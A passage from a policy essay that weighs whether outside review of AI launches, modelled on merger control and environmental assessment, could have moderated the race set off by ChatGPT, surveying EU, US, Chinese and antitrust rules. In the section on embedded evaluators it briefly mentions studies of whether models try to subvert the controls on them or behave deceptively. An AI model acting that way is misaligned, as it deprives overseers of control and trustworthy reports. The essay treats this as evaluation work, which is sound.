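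| EU Digital Services Act | 45 million monthly users in the EU | Assess risks before adding a feature with a likely critical impact | No approval in advance, but the Commission can fine a company and order changes | Society, but not rivals | Not at launch |
| California's SB 53 | Training with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report by the time of release | Nobody | Catastrophes | No |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much the same as California's | Much the same as California's | Nobody | Catastrophes | No |
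| China's rules on generative AI | A service for the public that could sway opinion | Security assessment and filing | The Cyberspace Administration | Public opinion and order, but not rivals | Yes, if OpenAI had offered it there |
| US Executive Order 14409 | Hacking ability above a classified threshold | Voluntary government access for up to 30 days | Nobody | National security | No |

### Rules that measure the model

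The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on those with "systemic risk". A model belongs to this group by default if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. OpenAI never published the figure for GPT-3.5. Epoch AI's rough estimate is about 2.6×10²⁴, so GPT-3.5 would exceed the threshold only if the true figure were nearly four times as high. GPT-4, at about 2×10²⁵, is above the threshold. The rule would therefore have covered the model behind Microsoft's new Bing, but not the one behind ChatGPT, which launched ten weeks earlier.

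The Commission can also designate a smaller model, based partly on how many people and businesses use it. GPT-3.5 might have qualified because of the companies that used it through the API. But the designation would have depended on the model's existing customers, and a plan to add a chat page would not have triggered it.

Developers can follow a code of practice to show that they comply with the Act. The Commission published the code in July 2025, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Signatories send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model's risks, normally before release, and update it if the way people use the model changes materially. Offering a model to the public on a free web page could well be such a change. If GPT-3.5 had been over the threshold, OpenAI might have had to update its report to cover ChatGPT.

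That report would hardly have mentioned Google, though. The code requires every signatory to assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other dangers to society, but the Act defines systemic risk as specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. A rival's decision to hurry its own reviewers doesn't fit that definition.

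California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about 40 times the estimate for GPT-3.5. Its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, far more than OpenAI earned in 2022. When such a developer releases a new model above the threshold, it must publish a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risk, but no official has to approve the summary. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage.

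The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in 2025, would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that dropped the ban and brought the law close to California's.

Training compute is a reasonable trigger for rules about a model's hazards, because it tracks the model's ability and the developer knows it before release. But it is a poor guide to how rivals will react to a launch, since nobody could have predicted ChatGPT's popularity from the compute used to train it.

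### Rules that look at the public

The strictest part of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) covers online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. Their owners must assess the risks to society every year, and again before they deploy any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The European Commission enforced the second duty in April 2024, when it opened proceedings against TikTok for failing to assess the risks before launching an app in France and Spain that rewarded people for watching videos. TikTok withdrew the rewards and promised not to bring them back in the EU.

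ChatGPT had no users on the day it launched, so the same duty could not have applied to it. The European Commission announced on 31 August 2026, 45 months after the launch, that it had designated ChatGPT a very large search engine (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain that the decision is based on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. They think the law might also cover plain chat, which doesn't necessarily search the web, as a "related system", but the question is open. ChatGPT offered only plain chat when it launched in November 2022.

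Microsoft's Bing has been under these rules since 2023. If Microsoft were adding a chatbot to Bing for the first time today, it would have to assess the risks beforehand, but a start-up launching the same chatbot on a website with no users yet would not. A threshold of 45 million users makes sense for harms that grow with the audience, but it covers large companies when they respond to a newcomer's launch and exempts the newcomer.

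The DSA covers effects on society better than effects on rivals. Companies must consider elections, public health, minors, mental well-being and the variety of the media. Vermeulen and Lemoine conclude that OpenAI should assess how ChatGPT's choice of sources affects the visibility of publishers, an effect similar to what happened to Stack Overflow. The law also lets approved researchers request a company's data. The group AlgorithmWatch is already using that right to study whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites. Similar access to OpenAI's data could help settle some of the disputes about ChatGPT's effects on websites and freelancers, though only after those effects have occurred.

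China's rules have the trigger that best fits ChatGPT, because they apply when a company offers a generative AI service to the public in mainland China. They took effect in August 2023 and exempt models that a company develops or uses without opening them to the public. A service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people needs a security assessment and a filing with the Cyberspace Administration of China before it opens. A company that builds an app, such as a new chat page, on a model already on file can usually go through a simpler local registration instead.

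The Chinese review requires providers to test for 31 risks, most of them about content, and its first concern is political speech. Its purpose is very different from preventing a race, and it did not stop companies from competing. Baidu unveiled Ernie Bot in March 2023 and opened it to everyone on 31 August, 168 days later, after it had approval. Baidu spent part of that time waiting for the rules themselves. In the meantime, Alibaba and iFlytek unveiled their own chatbots. A review that delays a service's public opening but not its announcement may leave much of the pressure on rivals in place. Still, the Chinese rules show that a government can make public access the trigger for review, and a democracy could copy that without the censorship.

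### Voluntary testing in the United States

The federal government has no power to approve AI launches. In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, 2026). Companies can decline, and officials can't block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026).

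The order covers models whose hacking abilities exceed a classified benchmark. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which don't rely on developers' money, assess the standards while cleared agencies keep the final decision. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, the White House finalised its testing framework in August but had not published it. Whatever the classified benchmark is, GPT-3.5 would have been far below any sensible 2026 threshold for dangerous hacking.

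On 29 September the White House published an "Accord on Super Intelligence", using Trump's preferred term for AI in general. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Microsoft is not among the signatories. The voluntary accord covers internal controls, audits and oversight by boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

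### Proposals to pace the frontier

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that companies could soon automate AI research, and that AI's abilities might then grow faster than anyone could understand or control. They wrote that each company and country is under strong pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown or for a body to approve products.

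John Schulman, who had worked on OpenAI's chat interface in 2022, was one of the signatories. He wrote that the statement helped create common knowledge that companies might need to coordinate, and that he would like them to start designing ways to do so before the government gets involved. OpenAI and Anthropic lacked that common knowledge in November 2022.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed something closer to a launch review. In September he called for companies to improve their models more slowly (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). On 30 November he outlined legislation (summarised in Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or put one to use internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine each model for dangers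 in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Companies would also have to give outside evaluators roughly the same access as an employee.

Under this plan, the government could block a model's release, or even a company's internal use of it, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. The government would have to follow a defined procedure to avoid arbitrary or secret decisions. No American regulator now has this power over AI models.

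The plan also includes a "speed limit", under which a model significantly more capable than earlier ones could not help build its successors until a waiting period had passed. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relayed a Reuters report that Amodei has 60 to 90 days in mind for the law. Anthropic has adopted 14 days for itself as an experiment. The waiting period is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves without people. It would limit research rather than launches, since a company could still sell the model to customers during that time.

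None of this would have stopped ChatGPT. GPT-3.5 was no more capable in November 2022 than the version developers were already using, it played no serious part in building GPT-4, and it would have passed any reasonable test for biological or cyber danger. Amodei's fifth principle comes closest to addressing the problem, because under it legislation would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the whole industry. But ChatGPT barely advanced capabilities. A regulator could hold every developer to an agreed pace and still allow a launch like ChatGPT's, which led Google to rush its reviewers.

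In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that Anthropic can pull other companies towards safer practices, more strongly when it leads, but acknowledges that "being ahead also accelerates the field". The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replied that leading makes others race on capabilities as well as on safety, which is a bad trade-off if even the leader's safety is inadequate. Under Amodei's outline, no one is responsible for weighing these two effects when a company launches something.

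Amodei also wants to keep companies liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. But liability is unlikely to cover harm that a company's launch causes through a rival's response. If someone had been injured after following Bard's advice on diving, a court would have looked at whether Google took reasonable care in releasing Bard, and paid little attention to OpenAI's decision to launch first.

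Anthropic's voluntary steps do at least slow it down. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that the company had put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Amodei called that a substantial delay, since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. OpenAI may have brought its chatbot forward by three and a half months, which is a long time by the same standard.

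Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027 and say that AI will be a priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects the Trump administration to veto whatever they pass.

### Assessors without a veto

Some outside evaluators already work inside AI companies. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The team's six members use Anthropic's equipment and offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that much of the evidence about safety is too sensitive to publish, so the company lets independent people see it and report what they conclude. Evaluators should not own shares in the company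 or depend on it for money.

OpenAI followed a month later. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Sam Altman had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months, with access limited to an agreed scope. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a study of whether models try to subvert the controls on them. According to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce will spend six weeks on OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception.

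These assessors can't stop a launch. They can publish, but within limits. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR was free to disclose the removal and give its main conclusions, so readers know how much is missing but have to take METR's judgement largely on trust.

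Anthropic said it made the cuts because the information could accelerate other AI developers. A company that can judge whether a few paragraphs might accelerate its competitors can ask the same question about a product.

Assessors of this kind would be well placed to help with a review of wider effects. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model just before release misses dangers that depend on a company's procedures and on how it uses the model internally. The effects of a launch depend even less on the finished model, and more on the price, the date, the audience and the reasons for hurrying. An outsider working at OpenAI in mid-November 2022 would probably have heard about the two-week deadline and the rumour behind it. METR now has people at both OpenAI and Anthropic. If it had been at both companies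 then, it might have known that Anthropic was holding Claude back, though it would presumably have had to keep that secret. For now, the assessors study how models behave and how companies control them, and nobody has asked them to study launches.

### How a review of wider effects could work

There seems to be no published proposal for an outside body that would approve AI launches according to their effects on rivals. The closest proposals are Altman's and the AI Now Institute's. Altman told the US Senate in May 2023 that a new agency should license AI models above a certain level of capability. In 2018 the institute proposed "algorithmic impact assessments", modelled partly on environmental ones, for automated systems that public agencies use. Anyone designing an approval body for launches would have to borrow more from other fields, most usefully from merger control and environmental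 assessment.

Officials who review mergers face a similar problem, because they must predict how a market will change if a deal goes ahead. Under US law, companies planning a large merger notify the government and usually wait 30 days before completing it. In the 2022 fiscal year, companies reported about 3,150 deals, and officials asked for detailed information on fewer than 2% of them. To block a merger, officials must persuade a court. A launch review could work the same way, with a short filing for many products and a closer look at a few.

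The trigger for a filing would need to combine reach with novelty. As with a rule for the board, the terms of access are a better measure of reach than expected popularity. The rule could require a company to file when it first opens a kind of AI system to the general public without limiting the number of users, or when it removes a barrier such as a price or the need to write code. A slightly better model offered through the same page would not require a filing, so the four releases of November 2025 would mostly have been exempt.

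The filing could be a few pages long. For ChatGPT, it might have stated what was new about the access, how many users OpenAI expected, what the company would do if ten times as many came, and which rivals had something similar. The most useful part would be the company's own papers on why it chose the date, which would show whether a rumour had led it to bring the launch forward by months. Merger law sets a precedent by requiring companies to hand over studies that their executives used to judge a deal's effect on competition.

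A 30-day wait would have been a small burden. If OpenAI had filed on the day it set itself the two-week deadline, it could have launched in mid-December, about 17 days later than it did. Such a short delay would have achieved little unless somebody had used the time.

The reviewing body's main advantage would be that it could see several companies' plans at once. In November 2022 it might have known that Anthropic had no launch planned. It could not have told OpenAI this without revealing Anthropic's plans, and competition law limits what the companies can tell each other. A mandatory filing 30 days before each launch would help even if the body only ever announced that no filings were pending. OpenAI would then have known that no rival could launch within 30 days, and the rumour would have been less frightening.

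But once companies are used to this reassurance that nothing is pending, they will take silence to mean that somebody has filed, and they may start to hurry before the launch. The body could reduce the problem by reporting only at fixed intervals, or by never commenting, but then it would reassure nobody. Which is better depends on whether rumours or confirmed plans cause more haste, and there is little evidence on that.

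Environmental assessment offers a way to match the amount of work to the expected effects. A US agency that plans to build or permit something usually begins with a brief assessment, and writes a full impact statement only if it expects significant effects. The law requires the agency to study the effects before it decides, but doesn't force it to choose the least harmful option. A launch review on this model would leave the decision with the company but create a dated record of the effects it had foreseen.

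In 2025 the US Supreme Court decided an environmental law case about a planned 88-mile railway in Utah, which would carry crude oil. Opponents said the agency approving it should have studied the extra drilling that the line would encourage and the refining of the oil elsewhere. The Court held that the agency did not have to consider these, because they were separate projects that it did not regulate. The same reasoning would exclude nearly everything that mattered about ChatGPT's launch, including Google's decision to fast-track Bard, because Google was a separate company acting later. A law on AI launches would have to say explicitly that reviewers should count the foreseeable reactions of rivals, or a court might well tell them to ignore these.

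The reviewers could choose remedies well short of a ban, such as asking a company to warn schools and websites that a chatbot was coming, wait a few weeks, or admit users in stages. Staged access suits cases where nobody can predict demand. Suppose any company could skip the filing if it limited a new product to 100,000 users, but had to file before lifting the limit. The highest guess at OpenAI for ChatGPT's first week was 100,000 users, so the company would have expected to lose nothing by accepting the limit. It would have reached that limit within days. The queue for access might still have alarmed Google, but schools and websites would have had some weeks to prepare before everyone else got in.

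## What a launch review could cost or get wrong

Even a short delay denies the product's benefits to people who would have used it, such as the professionals who wrote faster with ChatGPT in Noy and Zhang's experiment. A review that weighs rivals' reactions is also problematic because it treats responding to competition as a possible harm.

### Protecting Google from a newcomer

Competition normally helps customers by forcing comfortable companies to improve. Google had kept its chatbot from the general public until OpenAI, a far smaller company, pushed it into releasing one. If a regulator had held ChatGPT back because Google would respond, it would have protected Google's search business.

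Such a rule could even reward threats. A large company could say it would cut its testing if a smaller rival launched, and reviewers would have to count this as a reason to delay the rival.

Reviewers could avoid some of this by counting only harmful reactions. If Google had answered ChatGPT with a better search engine, that would have been a benefit of the launch. The harm was that Google released Bard after two of its reviewers had recommended blocking it. But a government could deal with that directly by setting a minimum standard for Bard, much like the one in Qi's game, and let OpenAI launch anything that met the same standard.

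Liability would also put the cost on the company that cuts corners. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump and until March 2026 the White House's AI and crypto czar, prefers liability to an approval process. In *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, Constantin (2026) noted that the EU will apply strict product liability to standalone software from 9 December. Under strict liability, a victim doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless.

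This is a good reason to regulate hasty responses before regulating the launches that provoke them. But regulating responses wouldn't address every ecosystem effect. A standard for Bard would not have given schools or Stack Overflow any warning of ChatGPT, and Google could have met it while still putting more money and people into the race.

### Regulatory capture

Sacks also accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture", by which he means seeking rules that large companies can afford and start-ups can't. Replying to Dario Amodei's latest plan for regulation, he argued that a big laboratory with a single family of models can absorb the fixed costs, but that the plan would not work for the many small custom models businesses now use (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). In October he objected to a draft bill that would treat any model trained with more than 10²⁵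 operations as a frontier model. He thinks this would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley (24/7 Wall St., 2026, *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*). He is right that a fixed threshold covers more companies as computing gets cheaper, but lawmakers can raise it.

Amodei answers that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the leading companies and favour smaller ones. Kahn (2026) reported in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* that many of the rules Anthropic has supported exempt companies with low revenue or small training budgets. Kahn added that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules. Large chains probably find those rules easier to follow, but small restaurants survive.

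Exempting small companies would not work for a launch review. A revenue threshold like California's would have exempted OpenAI, and therefore ChatGPT, in 2022. The review would have to cover start-ups, so Sacks's point about fixed costs is a stronger objection to it than to Amodei's plan. A filing of a few pages would cost a start-up little, but a 30-day wait could hurt one that is running out of money far more than it would hurt Google.

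Who writes the rules also matters. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives can make AI more dangerous, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. Anthropic's lead is a reason for legislators to get advice from people who don't work for the leading companies, but it doesn't show that the rules Anthropic wants are bad.

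### Why a law is not a cartel

On 12 September 2026, Amodei called for AI development to slow down. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed the idea within nine hours. Six days later, four paying users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI, the company that makes Grok. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would make subscriptions less valuable. They want to represent paying subscribers across the United States.

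The plaintiffs also cite the July statement by AI employees as a sign that the coordination began earlier, according to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. They accept that each company may slow down by itself and that companies may ask the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption, but they oppose a joint decision by the companies.

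The hardest part of their case may be proving that there was an agreement at all. Several executives publicly supported a slower pace, but that is not the same as promising one another to delay a product. Such a promise could be illegal. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the good and bad effects of most agreements between competitors, but they usually condemn an agreement to limit output without considering the reasons for it, and a joint pause could look like one.

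Even if a court considered the reasons for a joint pause, it might not accept safety as a defence. An association of engineers once defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lower the quality of engineering and endanger the public. The US Supreme Court rejected the argument because the Sherman Act assumes that competition is good for the public. Felstead thinks that courts might be more lenient about catastrophic AI risks, but that a company's lawyers would still have good reason to advise against a joint pause.

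If Congress required a delay, companies would be obeying the law rather than making a deal with one another. Two drug companies waiting for approval aren't conspiring, even though each would sell its drug sooner without the rule. Companies profit when competition weakens, so the law doesn't let them decide among themselves how much competition is safe. Legislators have to defend their limits in public, and voters can remove them. But legislators may still pass a law that favours large companies, so requiring the delay by law doesn't remove the risk of capture.

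This affects who could run a launch review. A company's board can delay its own product because it acts alone, and a regulator can delay one if a statute gives it that power. But if OpenAI, Google and Anthropic set up a private body to approve one another's launches, they would run a serious legal risk. Felstead thinks they would be somewhat safer if each signed a separate contract with a shared auditor. Some risk would remain, because one company's failed test could still delay another's product.

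Amodei has asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for certain conversations about safety. Senators tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to a defense bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). The Trump administration has been hostile to the idea. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal antitrust agencies, said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an exemption (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He said this was his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic.

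In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts whether competitors who coordinate a slowdown for safety need special protection. Its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reported that most opposed a formal exemption but would welcome guidance from the antitrust agencies. One warned that industries have often used safety as cover for anticompetitive standards. Another preferred regulation in advance, arguing that the major developers had shown that their incentives don't protect the public.

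A third expert objected to asking antitrust officials to weigh safety against competition, a task that is outside their expertise and may conflict with the engineers' case. Merger control is a useful model for a launch review, but the officials who run it may be the wrong people to carry one out. Congress would need to give the work to another body and say clearly what it should weigh.

### Learning from a release

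OpenAI argues that releasing AI early makes it safer. Its *Planning for AGI and beyond*, from February 2023, favoured a gradual transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. This would let people see what the systems can do, adapt the economy and pass laws while the stakes are still fairly low. The company's *How we think about safety and alignment* calls this approach "iterative deployment". OpenAI reasons that if AI improves in a continuous series of steps, developers can learn from each system how to make the next one safe.

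ChatGPT illustrates this argument. By Epoch AI's estimates, GPT-4 took about eight times as much computing power to train as GPT-3.5. If OpenAI had held back its chat assistant until GPT-4 came out in March 2023, many people's first chatbot would have been the much stronger model. Release also prompts institutions to act. Stack Overflow banned AI-generated posts soon after ChatGPT came out, and a warning alone might not have led it to do so.

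A delay can also make the next public release a larger jump, because laboratories keep improving their models while the public waits. This objection is serious only for long delays. If training compute grows fivefold a year, a one-month delay makes the jump in compute only about 14% larger, but a one-year delay makes it five times as large.

Gradual release also requires time between releases. The Astral Codex Ten post *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* argued that a company that wanted society to adjust would wait until people had adapted to one system before releasing the next. OpenAI released GPT-4 only 104 days after ChatGPT. By then Microsoft had unveiled the new Bing and Google had announced Bard, so the public had several chatbots to adapt to at once.

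A company can also learn from a release without giving everyone access on the first day. In 2019 OpenAI first released only a smaller version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared that people would use the full one to produce deceptive or abusive text. OpenAI now considers this too cautious. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*, Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, disagreed, arguing that the staged release was already iterative deployment.

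A limited release can reveal a lot about the model, but much less about ecosystem effects. If 100,000 people each have five conversations with a chatbot, and a fault appears once in every 10,000 conversations, OpenAI would see it about 50 times.

Releasing in stages can still give some people time to prepare. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) modelled the release of an AI that can find security flaws in software. Attackers only need a working exploit, while defenders must find the flaw, write and test a patch, and wait for users to install it. Defenders did better when they got the AI first than when everyone got it at once or nobody did. Mozilla, for example, used Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser before the model's public release.

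Landolt and colleagues estimated the model's abilities by questioning a panel of language models, so their exact results deserve caution. They also studied hacking, where the defenders are fairly clear. Teachers could have used early access to ChatGPT to redesign homework, but it would have helped freelance writers much less, because their clients would need them less anyway.

OpenAI's argument also leaves out how its release affected other companies' ability to learn. Google already knew about Bard's faults from its own testers, but the race made it less willing to wait and address them. The benefits of learning are a strong reason not to keep a chatbot from the public for a year, but not a strong reason to skip a few weeks of limited access.

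### Rivals outside the rules

At the end of March 2023, the hosts of the podcast Hard Fork asked Sundar Pichai about the open letter calling for a six-month pause, and why he couldn't simply email his engineers and tell them to stop. He replied, "But if others aren't doing that, so what does that mean?" (Mollman, 2023, *Google CEO won’t commit to pausing A.I. development*). He saw no effective way to pause without involving governments.

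Pichai had opened Bard to the public ten days earlier, so he had an interest in saying this. But he was largely right about a company acting alone. Felstead notes that no laboratory paused after the letter, and quotes Anthropic's warning that if one company paused alone, it would only change which company led. Pichai's objection therefore supports a rule that binds all the main companies, rather than reliance on voluntary restraint.

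A national rule would still not cover what foreign companies launch abroad. Sacks argues that an approval agency would handicap the United States against China, which would not adopt the same limits. That handicap would be greater with limits on research than with a launch review, since a company can keep training models while it waits to release a product. A government can also apply the review to foreign services offered in its country, so a Chinese company couldn't win American users by skipping it. It could win users elsewhere, but a 30-day wait would give it little time. Chinese companies face delays at home too, as Baidu did with Ernie Bot.

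Open-weight models are harder to cover. Once a developer abroad has posted a model, people can copy it anywhere, and no regulator can recall the copies. A review could cover an American company that offered the model through a free chat page, but not the original release. It could therefore miss releases like that of DeepSeek's R1, which alarmed both OpenAI and Nvidia's investors. Even a well-run review would leave this gap, and long delays would make it worse by giving people more reason to switch to unreviewed models.

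A filing could also start a rumour. Suppose OpenAI files on 1 March, planning to launch on 31 March, and Google hears about it on 10 March. If Google also has to file and wait 30 days, it can't launch before 9 April. The waiting period would protect OpenAI's lead and give it less reason to hurry. But a company not covered by the rules could launch on 11 March, and Google could still announce a chatbot immediately and launch it later, as it did with Bard. Companies might also file for unfinished products to hold a place, so filings would need to expire.

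### Ten false alarms for each harmful launch

Reviewers would let some harmful launches through and delay some harmless ones. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 launches a year meet the conditions for a review, and that 20 of them would do serious harm through their effects on rivals or the public. Because forecasts are weak, the reviewers flag only half of the harmful launches, along with a tenth of the harmless ones. They would then miss 10 harmful launches and flag 98 harmless ones.

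They would catch 10 harmful launches and miss the other 10. They would also flag 98 of the 980 harmless launches, or almost ten for each harmful one they caught. The table shows how this changes if harmful launches are rarer or forecasts are better.

| Assumptions | Harmful launches flagged | Harmless launches flagged | Harmless launches flagged for each harmful one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% harmful; reviewers flag 50% of these and 10% of the rest | 10 of 20 | 98 of 980 | 9.8 |
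| 0.5% harmful; same forecasts | 2.5 of 5 | 99.5 of 995 | 40 |
| 2% harmful; reviewers flag 80% of these and 5% of the rest | 16 of 20 | 49 of 980 | 3.1 |

If the reviewers had a veto and used it to delay every flagged launch by six months, the 98 harmless products in the first row would lose a total of 588 months. A veto could still be worth it, but only if each month of delay to a harmful launch prevented about ten times as much harm as a month of delay to a harmless one causes.

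Now suppose that companies only have to file a month before launch. Most can do this while they finish the product, so they lose no time. If a tenth of the harmless launches lose the full month, the delays add up to 98 months. The reviewers can ask companies to warn schools or admit users in stages, but can't stop a launch. If these requests delay each of the 98 harmless launches they flag by half a month, the total rises to 147 months, a quarter of the delay under the veto. The filing duty would then prevent more harm per month of delay than the veto if it prevented more than a quarter as much harm overall.

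That advantage depends on letting companies keep working while they wait. If all 980 harmless launches lost a month, the filing duty would cause 980 months of delay in total, far more than the veto. Its designers would also have to avoid the "long queues" that Sacks expects from what he calls a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that license American drivers. As with mergers, a company could be allowed to go ahead after 30 days unless officials had raised a concern, so a slow office would not hold up every product.

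The earlier example forecast for ChatGPT, also with invented numbers, gave a 12% chance that Google would rush out a chatbot. If reviewers delayed every launch with a 12% chance of causing serious harm, about seven in eight of the delayed launches would not have caused it. A 12% chance is a poor basis for a six-month ban, but it is enough to justify asking a company why it has moved its launch forward.

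Reviewers with a veto would also find it hard to learn from their mistakes. If they delayed a harmless product, nobody would see that its rivals would have reacted calmly. They would also have good reason to delay too much, because everyone would see the damage from a harmful launch they had approved. Under a filing duty, most launches would go ahead roughly on time, so researchers could compare the forecasts with what happened and find out whether anyone can predict these effects well enough to justify stronger powers.
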